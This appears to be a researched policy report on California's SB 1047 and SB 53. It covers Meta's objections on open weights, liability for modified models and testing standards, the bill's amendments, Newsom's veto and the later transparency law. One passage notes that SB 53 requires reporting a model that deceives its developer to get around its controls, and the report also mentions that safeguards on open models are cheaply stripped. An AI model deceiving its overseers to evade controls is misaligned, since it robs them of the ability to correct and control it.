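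The final text omitted deletion from its list of remedies and based the penalties on the cost of computing power alone. Penalties applied only to violations from 1 January 2026 onward and required harm or an imminent threat. An injunction required neither harm nor an imminent threat, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release because the developer had not done the required testing. Wiener's assurance in June that the state could act only in extreme circumstances fits the final rules on penalties better than those on injunctions.

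The timing of a lawsuit would have been crucial for open weights. An injunction before release could have prevented the risk entirely. After release, a court could have ordered the company to stop distributing the model, but copies already downloaded would have remained in use.

The final text also included a provision, which received little attention, that voided any contract term shifting liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's product. Meta could have forbidden dangerous uses of a Llama model in its licence, but it could not have used the licence to make people who downloaded the model liable for Meta's own violations.

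### One model in four situations

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. On the assumptions above, the training costs about $150 million, so the model is a covered model. The company publishes the weights in 2026, and a terrorist group later uses the model to make a biological weapon that kills thousands of people.

If the group used the model unmodified, its copy counted as a derivative under the California Legislature's final text. The Attorney General would still have had to show that the company broke the rules and that the model materially enabled the attack by providing information an ordinary person could not reasonably have found elsewhere. If the company had tested the model as carefully as its peers and found nothing alarming, it would have had a good defence. If it had skipped the tests, or had seen the danger and released the model anyway, it could have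 faced a penalty of up to about $15 million for a first violation, plus damages.

Suppose the group first spent $50,000 on fine-tuning. That buys about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/800 of the amount needed to become a developer. Under the June text, the fine-tuned copy was clearly a derivative, and the company had to give reasonable assurance about it. The final text is unclear. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, that definition included a copy fine-tuned for $20 million but not one fine-tuned for $50,000.

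This result makes little sense, because fine-tuning that takes little compute is the easiest for a developer to foresee. It may have been a drafting mistake. The legal blog Inside Global Tech gave yet another reading of the clause, that derivatives needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. That does not match the words "not exceeding", which also appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

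The literal reading would probably not have protected the company from liability. The group's copy had still been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a court might have treated it as a covered model. The Attorney General could also have argued that the company materially enabled the attack by releasing the original. And the company's protocol had to assess the risks of fine-tuning, however much the fine-tuning cost. The dispute would therefore most likely have been about whether the company had tested what its model could do after someone removed the safeguards, and whether it had responded reasonably to the results.

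Whoever paid for a fine-tune above both thresholds would have become the developer of a new covered model and would have owed all the duties from before the fine-tuning began, including the safety protocol, testing and yearly audits. Because such a fine-tune would have cost about $42 million or more, the new developer would more likely have been another AI company than a terrorist group. The new model would no longer have been a derivative of the original company's model, so the original company would have been mostly free of responsibility, though its own protocol would still have had to address the possibility that its model would be used to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way.

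Finally, suppose that the group built the model into other software. The combination would have been a derivative, but the exclusion for software would have protected the company from liability for what the software did if the model had contributed little. The exclusion would have applied if the model had only translated the menus of a specialised biology program, but not if it had supplied the scientific reasoning that made the program dangerous. This rule might also have filled the gap left by the clause on cheap fine-tuning, because people usually run a fine-tuned model as part of some other program.

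### Had Meta released a covered model?

No, because when Sherman wrote, no model that Meta had released was close to the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest model it released while the bill was before the legislature, Llama 3.1 405B, came out a month after the letter. Meta's technical report gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the threshold. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token, gives the same figure for the model's 405 billion parameters and roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. At $2 a chip-hour, the training would have cost about $53 million, which is also well below the bill's $100 million condition.

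Other developers' models were also below the bill's compute threshold. The committee's staff wrote in June that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the compute needed to be covered. Foley & Lardner gave a higher estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 operations, but agreed that no existing model had reached 10^26.

The bill would not have covered people who fine-tuned Llama either, because its fine-tuning rules applied only to copies of covered models. Even in May 2026, Epoch AI's outside estimates included no Meta model above 10^26 operations. If those estimates are right, SB 1047 would not have covered any Meta model by then, even if Newsom had signed it.

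This weakens any suggestion that the bill threatened the Llama models startups were already using. Meta's objection was still relevant, because the duties began before training and companies plan large training runs well in advance. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed only 2.6 times as much compute to reach the threshold, and Meta could reasonably expect a later model to reach it.

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's answer

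Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made an argument very close to Meta's. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the bill would make a model's creator liable for other people's misuse of it, and predicted that developers would stop publishing their models in response. Like Sherman, she pointed out that smaller companies depend on models that larger ones give away.

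Lofgren also objected to the bill's kill switch requirement, arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. She conceded in the letter that the dangers of open models might turn out to justify such precautions, but argued that the evidence so far suggested otherwise. She cited a federal report from the month before, in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor models with published weights but not yet restrict them.

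Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) followed four days later. Wiener was right that the shutdown ("kill switch") duty did not extend to copies a developer had given away. His claim that the bill was "clear" on this was slightly overstated, because the legislature had not yet added the missing words about control.

Wiener said much less about liability in his letter. He wrote that developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to reduce them, and that the bill had changed several times in response to the open-source community. He did not say whether the original developer would be responsible if a stranger modified the model and caused a disaster. In fact, the developer could have been responsible if it had been careless, and this was intentional.

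The August amendments did not settle the disagreement. A 19 August letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), welcomed the added "flexibility and clarity" but said there were still "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### Could a careful developer still have published its weights?

Meta's best argument is that reasonable care would have been much harder to show for an open model than for a closed one. People can cheaply remove the safeguards in open-weights models. A company that publishes its weights has to rely almost entirely on the precautions it took before release, while one that keeps them private can also point to those it takes afterward.

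The final text could have made this disadvantage worse. Most of the companies a court would have compared Meta with kept their weights private, so Meta might have had to defend its safety protocol in comparison with protocols that included monitoring after release. A court might have accepted that open models need different precautions, but Meta could not have counted on that.

If a model's abilities were dangerous enough, keeping its weights private might have been the only adequate precaution. In that case, the bill would have worked as a ban on publishing that model. Wiener's statement that the bill did not ban open sourcing was true of the text, but the bill could still have had this effect.

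The best reply is that Meta had full control over the decision to publish. A company that knows strangers will remove a model's safeguards can have its own testers remove them before release and see what the model can then do. If the model offers no serious help towards a critical harm, the company can publish it and keep the test results as evidence that it took care. If the model does offer such help, the company has a reason to withhold the weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

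The bill would have required the Attorney General to prove a violation. It did not impose strict liability, which would have made Meta pay for harm however careful it had been. The requirement that the model had "materially" enabled the harm would also have protected a developer in some cases where the danger came mainly from the modifier. For example, if a group had fine-tuned a harmless model on its own secret research, the developer could have argued that the research, rather than the model, made the attack possible. That defence would have been weak if the model had contained the dangerous knowledge from the start and the group had merely removed the refusals.

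The reply is more convincing for the final text than for the June text. The June text would have required Meta to give reasonable assurance about derivatives made with up to 3 × 10^25 operations of further training, and the committee's own staff doubted that anyone could do so. The final text, at the end of August, would have required the care that a sensible company takes when it knows that others will alter its product. That would still have been a real burden, and a heavier one for Meta than for most of its rivals. But the duty applied to how carefully Meta decided what to release, and a third party's crime alone would not have made Meta liable.

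## Were Meta's other objections to SB 1047 accurate?

Meta's other objections to SB 1047 were partly accurate. Rob Sherman was right that nobody had settled how to test a model for catastrophic abilities, but the bill he criticised did not require developers to meet nonexistent standards. His warnings about startups and open releases were plausible predictions, but little direct evidence supported them. His complaint about differing state rules was a policy disagreement that could not be resolved by reading the bill.

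Sherman summed up the letter by writing that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe", put at risk the open models that startups rely on, depend on standards that did not exist and "introduce regulatory fragmentation" (quoted in Lacourt, 2024, *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*).

### Testing standards

Sherman's complaint about standards fitted the bill of early June better than the amended bill of 20 June. The earlier version required developers to "implement all covered guidance". That meant industry best practices, guidance from California's Frontier Model Division, which had not yet been created, and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The coalition letter that SIIA posted in May had complained that it was unclear what would count as best practice. One way to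 qualify for the limited duty exemption also relied on comparing a model with others on benchmarks that the division did not have to name until July 2026.

Amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted both provisions a week before Sherman's letter. The amended bill provided only that developers "shall consider" applicable guidance from the division, NIST and other reputable organisations. Where no guidance existed, developers would write their own tests.

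Before training a model, a developer had to describe specific tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and state which results would give reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to assess whether the finished model was reasonably capable of causing such harm. For biological weapons, a developer might have asked groups of biologists to plan a dangerous experiment with and without the model, and set a limit in advance on how much the model could help them. The bill did not specify that limit or how many biologists to recruit.

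This freedom is also the best support for Sherman's objection. The Attorney General could later have argued that the developer's tests were insufficient, and a court would have had no accepted standard for deciding. Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group that publishes open models) and Hugging Face (2024) raised the same problem in a letter to Wiener dated 8 August. They asked him to reconsider whether a developer acting in good faith could name tests sufficient to show that a model would not enable a critical harm, especially when the duty extended to derivatives.

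Others agreed that the science was immature. A 19 August letter published by House Science Committee Democrats called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped". Even Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly criticises the bill's opponents, concedes that industry practice for identifying everything a model can do was still developing.

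Wiener answered the point in August, after Lofgren had made it too. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he cited the safety commitments companies had made in Seoul and a draft NIST had just issued on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. This does not show that Sherman was wrong in June, because the draft came out in July, as did a NIST document on generative AI that discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. When Sherman wrote, the main NIST document that the committee's staff could point to was a general framework, published in January 2023, for managing AI risks. A company's promise to run tests also doesn't settle what result would be good enough.

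Wiener's better argument in the same letter was that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear, and that a bill referring to outside guidance could improve as the guidance did. Developers were also already running such tests, as Chris Painter of METR had told the Privacy Committee in June.

The August amendments addressed the most practical part of the problem. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing can be iterative, so a developer might not be able to specify its tests before it had trained anything. The final text let the developer describe a general testing procedure first and record the specific tests before release. Sherman had identified a real uncertainty, but he described it as a mandate that the committee had already removed.

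### Startups and small businesses

Sherman wrote that, for startups and small businesses, SB 1047 would "undermine their ability to compete and succeed" (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *Big Tech and the little guy*, an edition of Politico's California newsletter). The accuracy of this claim depends on whether it means that startups would have had duties under the bill or that they would have had fewer free models to use.

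Almost no startups, researchers or universities would have had duties under the bill, because of its $100 million cost condition. The committee's staff pointed out that only the legislature could change that figure, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face predicted that startups, researchers and universities would soon exceed the bill's computing threshold as technology improved, but they overlooked the cost condition. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million with chips at $2 an hour, a one-third fall in that price would cut the cost to about $93 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model.

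The June text might eventually have covered some startups that fine-tuned other developers' models. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the amount of fine-tuning that made a company a developer under the bill, and the text set no minimum cost. In August, Wiener added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Calvin noted that no agency could change that minimum.

According to Brookings, perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill was that it directly applied to startups, small businesses and academics. Its examples come from Fei-Fei Li, the Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz. Sherman did not make that claim in his published statements. He argued that startups would suffer because larger companies would stop giving models away.

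That argument has some merit. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reported that people had downloaded Meta's Llama more than 300 million times by August 2024. If Meta had kept its next large model private, some of Llama's users would have had to pay for access to a comparable model or use a weaker one.

But the loss would have been smaller than Sherman's wording suggests. Startups would have lost only future models that were large enough to fall under the bill and that their developers chose to withhold. They might also have found substitutes abroad. LAist reported that three of the six leading open models at the time came from China, according to a ranking that Ion Stoica, an opponent of the bill, had helped devise.

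Industry groups disagreed on how the bill would hurt startups. Sherman feared that startups would have fewer models to build on. The Chamber of Progress told the committee that the bill gave "special treatment" to models built on those of the largest companies, so fewer newcomers would train their own. Both effects are possible, but the first would work against the second, because newcomers have more reason to train their own models when companies publish fewer.

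Supporters of the bill pointed to CalCompute, a public computing cluster it would have set up for startups, researchers and others. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also praised CalCompute. But it was a weak substitute for free models, because the bill's final text made it depend on money that legislators had not yet appropriated.

### Would companies have stopped publishing weights?

Mozilla, which had no obvious reason to help Meta, supported Sherman's prediction about open releases. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla said it had fought large technology companies for over 25 years. It feared that the bill would leave AI in the hands of a few of them, harm the open-source community and make AI less safe.

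In a more specific joint letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face supported the goal of responsible development, but thought the bill would "directly harm" the researchers, academics and small businesses that depend on open models. They compared an AI developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also thought the bill defined open-source models too narrowly, because developers often publish models with some legal or technical restrictions. They wanted significant changes to the bill's "fundamental structure", but did not ask legislators to defeat it.

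Their comparison with a word processor is weaker than it looks, because a word processor contributes almost nothing to a kidnapping, while SB 1047 was about models that might help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise make. The bill also would have required developers to guard only against mass casualties and comparably severe harm, not every crime. The letter is good evidence that independent supporters of open models shared Meta's concern, although Hugging Face also had a business interest in a steady supply of models. It is not evidence about what Meta or any other large developer would have done, and it names no planned release that was at risk.

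Lofgren came closer to providing such evidence. In her letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, she argued that the risk of companies leaving California or withholding models from it was "not entirely speculative". She cited Meta's recent decision not to release advanced multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe. The decision shows that Meta was willing to keep a model out of a large market. But European law differs from SB 1047 in many ways, so the decision is weak evidence that a duty to take care would have had the same effect.

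Meta's 2024 releases cannot settle the question either, since the bill would not have covered any of them. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no company ever had to choose between publishing a covered model and keeping it private.

The strongest evidence that the bill would have deterred open releases is the logic of the bill itself. Brookings accepts that it would have made open release more difficult wherever a jury might find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. Its article cites an estimate that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that took this estimate seriously would have had to think hard before publishing a model with dangerous knowledge.

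Both Brookings and Wiener replied that developers faced much of this risk anyway. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, stressed that existing law already exposed developers to lawsuits over models of any size. This is a good reason to think the bill's additional deterrent was modest. The bill still added some deterrent, because an ordinary victim would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused a particular injury, whereas the Attorney General would have had written duties to enforce, a safety protocol to compare with the developer's conduct, and penalties based on the cost of training.

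Sherman's claim that the bill would make AI less safe is the hardest to support. Open models do have safety advantages. The three organisations noted that researchers and regulators can examine them more easily, and the committee's staff agreed that closed models do not get this collective scrutiny. The staff also noted that anyone can alter an open model for harmful purposes. Discouraging companies from publishing harmless models would reduce scrutiny for no benefit, but SB 1047 was most likely to discourage the release of models that had performed alarmingly in tests. Outside scrutiny of those models would have to be very valuable to outweigh the danger of giving everyone a copy, and Sherman does not argue that it is in the published extracts from the letter.

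### Regulating uses, and leaving the matter to Washington

Many opponents thought that California should regulate the use of AI rather than the development of models. Sherman came close to this argument when he objected to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", but others stated it more clearly. The California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", and that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) made the same objection.

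They reason that the same model can help a student with homework or a terrorist with a weapon, so regulating models burdens both uses. A rule about weapons would burden only the terrorist. Regulators can also tailor rules for hospitals, banks or power companies to the risks of each.

Punishing the user works well when the user is a hospital, but much less well when the user is a terrorist, who is already breaking the law and whom a fine will not deter. If thousands of people have died, it also comes too late to help them. Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, told LAist that liability frightened technology companies because they were not used to the standards that applied to nearly every other product.

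Wiener also pointed out that California was regulating uses of AI at the same time. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he listed nine other bills, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. He said several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. He did not name the companies, so this is not evidence against Meta in particular, but it does suggest that some opponents of SB 1047 were not ready to support regulating uses instead.

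Brookings treats the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a genuine disagreement rather than one of the misrepresentations. That seems right. But for the narrow class of harms in SB 1047, the case for acting before release is stronger than the case for relying on rules about use.

Meta has published little about the role of the states. Its complaint about "regulatory fragmentation" is that a company has to follow different rules in different places, which does not by itself mean that only Congress should act. The California Chamber of Commerce went further and told the committee that the bill would create inconsistencies with federal regulations.

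The risk of fragmentation was real but lay mostly in the future, because no other state had passed a comparable law. Wiener had also taken SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order on AI, and the bill defined an AI model similarly. The European Union's comparable threshold was ten times lower. Under its final text, SB 1047 would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Nor would it apply where its requirements strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract.

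Wiener's main answer was that Congress would probably not act. He told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since people stored data on floppy disks. The US had no national law on data privacy or net neutrality, and California had legislated on both. In July, Wiener told startup founders that he had no confidence the federal government would act on AI, and LAist reported his concern that the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a law equivalent to SB 1047, so waiting for one would have meant having no such rules. California's legislators did not have the option of a single national law in 2024, though one might still be better than several state laws.

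Sherman also warned that the bill would deter AI innovation in California. This warning has the same weakness as the threat to leave the state, because moving its offices would not have exempted a company that still did business there. The bill might have discouraged some development everywhere, but it gave companies little reason to do the same work in another state.

### Claims that Meta did not make

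The most notorious claim about SB 1047 was that it would send developers to prison. The claim came from a letter that Y Combinator organised and more than 130 startup founders signed. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

People could easily attribute to Meta the claim that developers would go to prison if a model they released caused harm, because Wiener also condemned that claim as "false and absurd" in his 25 June response to Sherman's letter. Korte and Gardiner reported Wiener's remark in their item about Meta, but added that Y Combinator critics had made the claim. None of Sherman's published words mention prison.

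The claim was wrong, though it had a basis in the June bill, which required a certification under penalty of perjury. Brookings explains that a perjury conviction in California requires proof that the person wilfully stated something they knew to be false. A developer that honestly misjudged its model would not have committed perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce's warning of "potential criminal liability" was more accurate, because an executive who lied in a certification could have faced charges.

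Brookings also criticises the claim that developers would have had to prove or guarantee that every possible use of their models was safe, a much stricter standard than reasonable assurance. The article attributes versions of this claim to researchers at the California Institute of Technology and to Li, and does not accuse Meta of any of the misrepresentations it discusses. Korte and Gardiner reported that for months Meta and Google had mostly let trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress speak for them. Meta may therefore have benefited from the Chamber of Progress's exaggerations about startups, but that reporting is not enough to attribute them to Meta.

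### What the August amendments changed

Besides changing the standard of care and the rules for derivative models, the August amendments changed who would supervise developers and what they had to do before release.

| Subject | Text of 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
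| Specific tests | Named before training | Recorded before release |
| Outside audits | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2026, a yearly audit that a developer did not need to pass before release |
| Prices | A public, uniform price schedule for commercial access to covered models | No requirement |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the division | Published with redactions, and available in full to the Attorney General |

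The best-known change was the removal of the Frontier Model Division. LAist reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made this one of its conditions for supporting the bill, and Wiener had told the Y Combinator audience that he was open to it. The published extracts from Sherman's letter do not mention the division. Calvin wrote that some stakeholders had worried about excessive institutional overhead, and that the division's three most important tasks went to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The removal therefore did little for developers worried about changing thresholds, although the board now had to approve any change.

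Anthropic also asked for limits on enforcement before harm had occurred. Brookings considered the resulting change the most significant amendment and thought it greatly weakened the bill. But it overstated the change by writing that the Attorney General could no longer sue before harm was imminent. The Attorney General could still seek injunctions, though Calvin noted that existing law would require a threat of irreparable injury.

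The amendments helped Meta most on testing, by letting a developer choose its specific tests after seeing what the model could do. They also dropped the price schedule, which startups and larger companies had criticised. The final text was stricter on audits in one respect, because the yearly checks would have begun two years earlier. The bill would still have regulated the development of models, and would have done so before Congress acted, so Sherman's objections on both points applied to it as much as to the version he read in June.

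## Did Meta oppose SB 53, the bill that followed the veto?

Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53. Three official lists of the bill's opponents, from July and September 2025, do not include the company, and nobody from Meta spoke against the bill when the Assembly's privacy committee heard it in those months. When Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step. But most of the organisations that opposed the bill were associations that Meta worked with, and some of them repeated Meta's complaint from 2024 about responsibility for models that others modify.

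### Newsom's reasons and Meta's

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face "clear and enforceable" consequences. He objected to how SB 1047 defined the models it would regulate and the requirements for them.

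Newsom's warning about smaller, specialised models was part of a wider complaint that a bill covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. A covered model that suggested recipes would have faced the same strict rules as one that helped run a power grid. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and updated as the technology changed.

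Some of Newsom's reasoning resembles Sherman's letter. Both worried that the bill would hold back innovation. Newsom's remark that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was still developing guidance on national security risks is similar to Sherman's point that testing standards were unsettled. Newsom's interest in how people use a model is also close to Sherman's complaint that the bill placed disproportionate obligations on developers.

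Newsom's veto message does not address Meta's main objection. It does not mention open models, the publication of weights, or a developer's liability for what other people do with its model. It does not mention startups either. Sherman had warned of "regulatory fragmentation" from state rules, but Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. The veto therefore gave little reassurance to a company that hoped to avoid any state law on frontier models.

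### What the working group recommended

Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to suggest a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They invited comments on a draft in March 2025 and published their final report on 17 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report at length in *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

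The group recommended that developers disclose the risks of their models and what they do to reduce them, citing the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. It also recommended an incident reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and suggested that legislators consider broad protection for whistleblowers. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so rules that cover only illegal conduct may not protect an employee who reports it.

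The group thought disclosure alone would not be enough, because a developer can disclose only what it knows, so it called independent assessment "essential". *SB 53*, an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, gives the reasons: thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, have more varied backgrounds than a company's own staff, and have no commercial ties to the developer.

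The group was wary of simple thresholds. It thought that computing power, if legislators used it at all, would work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. It cautioned against thresholds based on company size because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential model.

It is unclear whether Meta commented on the draft. In July, the committee's staff quoted a passage from the final report that summarizes the feedback by theme, such as doubts about whether enough qualified evaluators existed, but doesn't name anyone who gave it.

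Wiener did not follow all of the group's advice. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticised that bill for selecting models by size. It also added a revenue threshold of the kind the group had warned against. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests he objected less to a crude threshold when it triggered lighter duties.

### What SB 53 asked of developers

In April 2025 the bill covered only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener waited for the working group's report before adding the transparency duties in July.

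The version of SB 53 that reached Newsom requires a large frontier developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if they could, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using a model inside the company. The bill lets each developer decide what these policies are, so one company might add safeguards once a model could help a novice plan a biological attack, while another might wait until the model could help an expert.

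SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The bill counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, so a company that publishes weights must publish the same report as one that sells access.

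Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

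The whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or about a breach of the disclosure rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

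These duties removed or reduced most of what Sherman had objected to a year earlier.

| Meta's objection to SB 1047 | What SB 53 did instead |
|---|---|
| Developers could be liable for what others did with their models | Created no new liability for harm |
| Developers had to meet testing standards that did not exist | Let developers choose and describe their own tests and thresholds |
| Open-source providers faced unrealistic obligations | Imposed no duty to be able to shut a model down |
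| Startups would lose access to free models | Gave developers less reason to withhold weights |
| State rules would fragment regulation | Remained a state law, but let California recognise equivalent federal rules |

The largest change was to liability. Wiener told the July hearing, "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," according to a CalMatters transcript. The state can fine a developer for breaking the bill's rules, but not for a disaster that someone else caused with the developer's model.

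The argument about shutdowns had also changed considerably by the July amendments, in which committee staff proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. Developers that no longer controlled the model were exempt. The September version dropped the disclosure.

Meta had also accepted similar duties voluntarily. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would write into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The office had an interest in making the bill look uncontroversial, and companies could break voluntary commitments without being fined. Still, those commitments would have made it awkward for Meta to argue publicly that it could not publish a safety framework.

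### What legislators cut in September

The Assembly privacy committee strengthened SB 53 in July. On 5 September, after negotiations with industry and the governor's staff, legislators weakened it again. The committee had to hold another hearing six days later.

| Subject | Before 5 September | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
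| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General could make them by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Sent confidentially to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| False statements | No exception for honest mistakes | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

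The higher revenue threshold made no difference to Meta, whose revenue was far above both figures. Removing the audit requirement did affect Meta, because an auditor would have checked every year whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance.

The lower penalty mattered too. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe the full duties. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. But SB 1047's penalties required harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets the state fine a company for failing to publish a document, and those fines could add up if the company broke several rules.

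Many of the cuts match requests in a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups sent in July. The groups objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, the inclusion of contractors, and the lack of an exception for unintentional false statements. They also asked that developers be allowed to use existing documents, such as the "model cards" that companies publish with new models, in place of a new report, and the September text allowed this. At the July hearing, the chamber's representative, Ronak Daylami, said its members were "heavily concerned" about audits.

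Legislators did not grant all of the groups' requests. They refused a 60-day period to correct violations, and the bill did not state that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model.

The committee's staff wrote that the changes addressed "opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed them at the September hearing to negotiations with both the governor's administration and stakeholders. It is not known whether Meta itself asked for any of the changes.

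### Meta's statements and its silence

When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, an unnamed Meta spokesperson said in a written statement that the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction". The statement, quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, is the best evidence of Meta's own view. An automated AllMind news summary, written while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, attributed nearly the same words to Meta and described them as qualified support. The summary is a weak source, but it suggests that Meta had been saying something similar before the outcome was certain.

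Meta praised the law in one sentence on the day Newsom signed it, too late to help the bill pass. KQED introduced the statement by writing that other AI developers "got behind Wiener's effort" this time, which overstates Meta's support. Anthropic had registered its support before the bill passed and sent a lobbyist to the September hearing to say so.

By contrast, Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, from a site run by Government Technology, names Meta and OpenAI as "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill". It cites a letter from OpenAI to Newsom warning of duplicated and burdensome requirements, but no letter, testimony or statement from Meta. It mentions the technology industry's spending on political committees, and may have treated Meta's share as opposition to SB 53. It also wrongly says that the bill covered companies that had invested more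 than $100 million in a model. SB 53 had no such cost condition, though SB 1047 did.

The legislature's records support KQED's account better. The committee's July analysis lists six organisations that opposed the bill outright or unless amended, and its September analysis lists nine. SB 1047 had 21 such opponents at the comparable hearing in June 2024. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists eight as of 9 September. Meta is not on any of the three SB 53 lists, and neither are Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

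A company that was vocally opposing the bill would probably have appeared on at least one of the three lists, though such lists can be incomplete or out of date. The Senate's list omits Anthropic, which supported the bill, and the Chamber of Progress, which opposed it, but both appear on the Assembly's list two days later. The Assembly's staff also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

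At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. According to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them," and added that they had not come to the hearing. Dixon pointed out that Wiener had met with them. The exchange is good evidence that the large companies had no declared position less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Meeting with Wiener also gave them a private way to tell him what they wanted.

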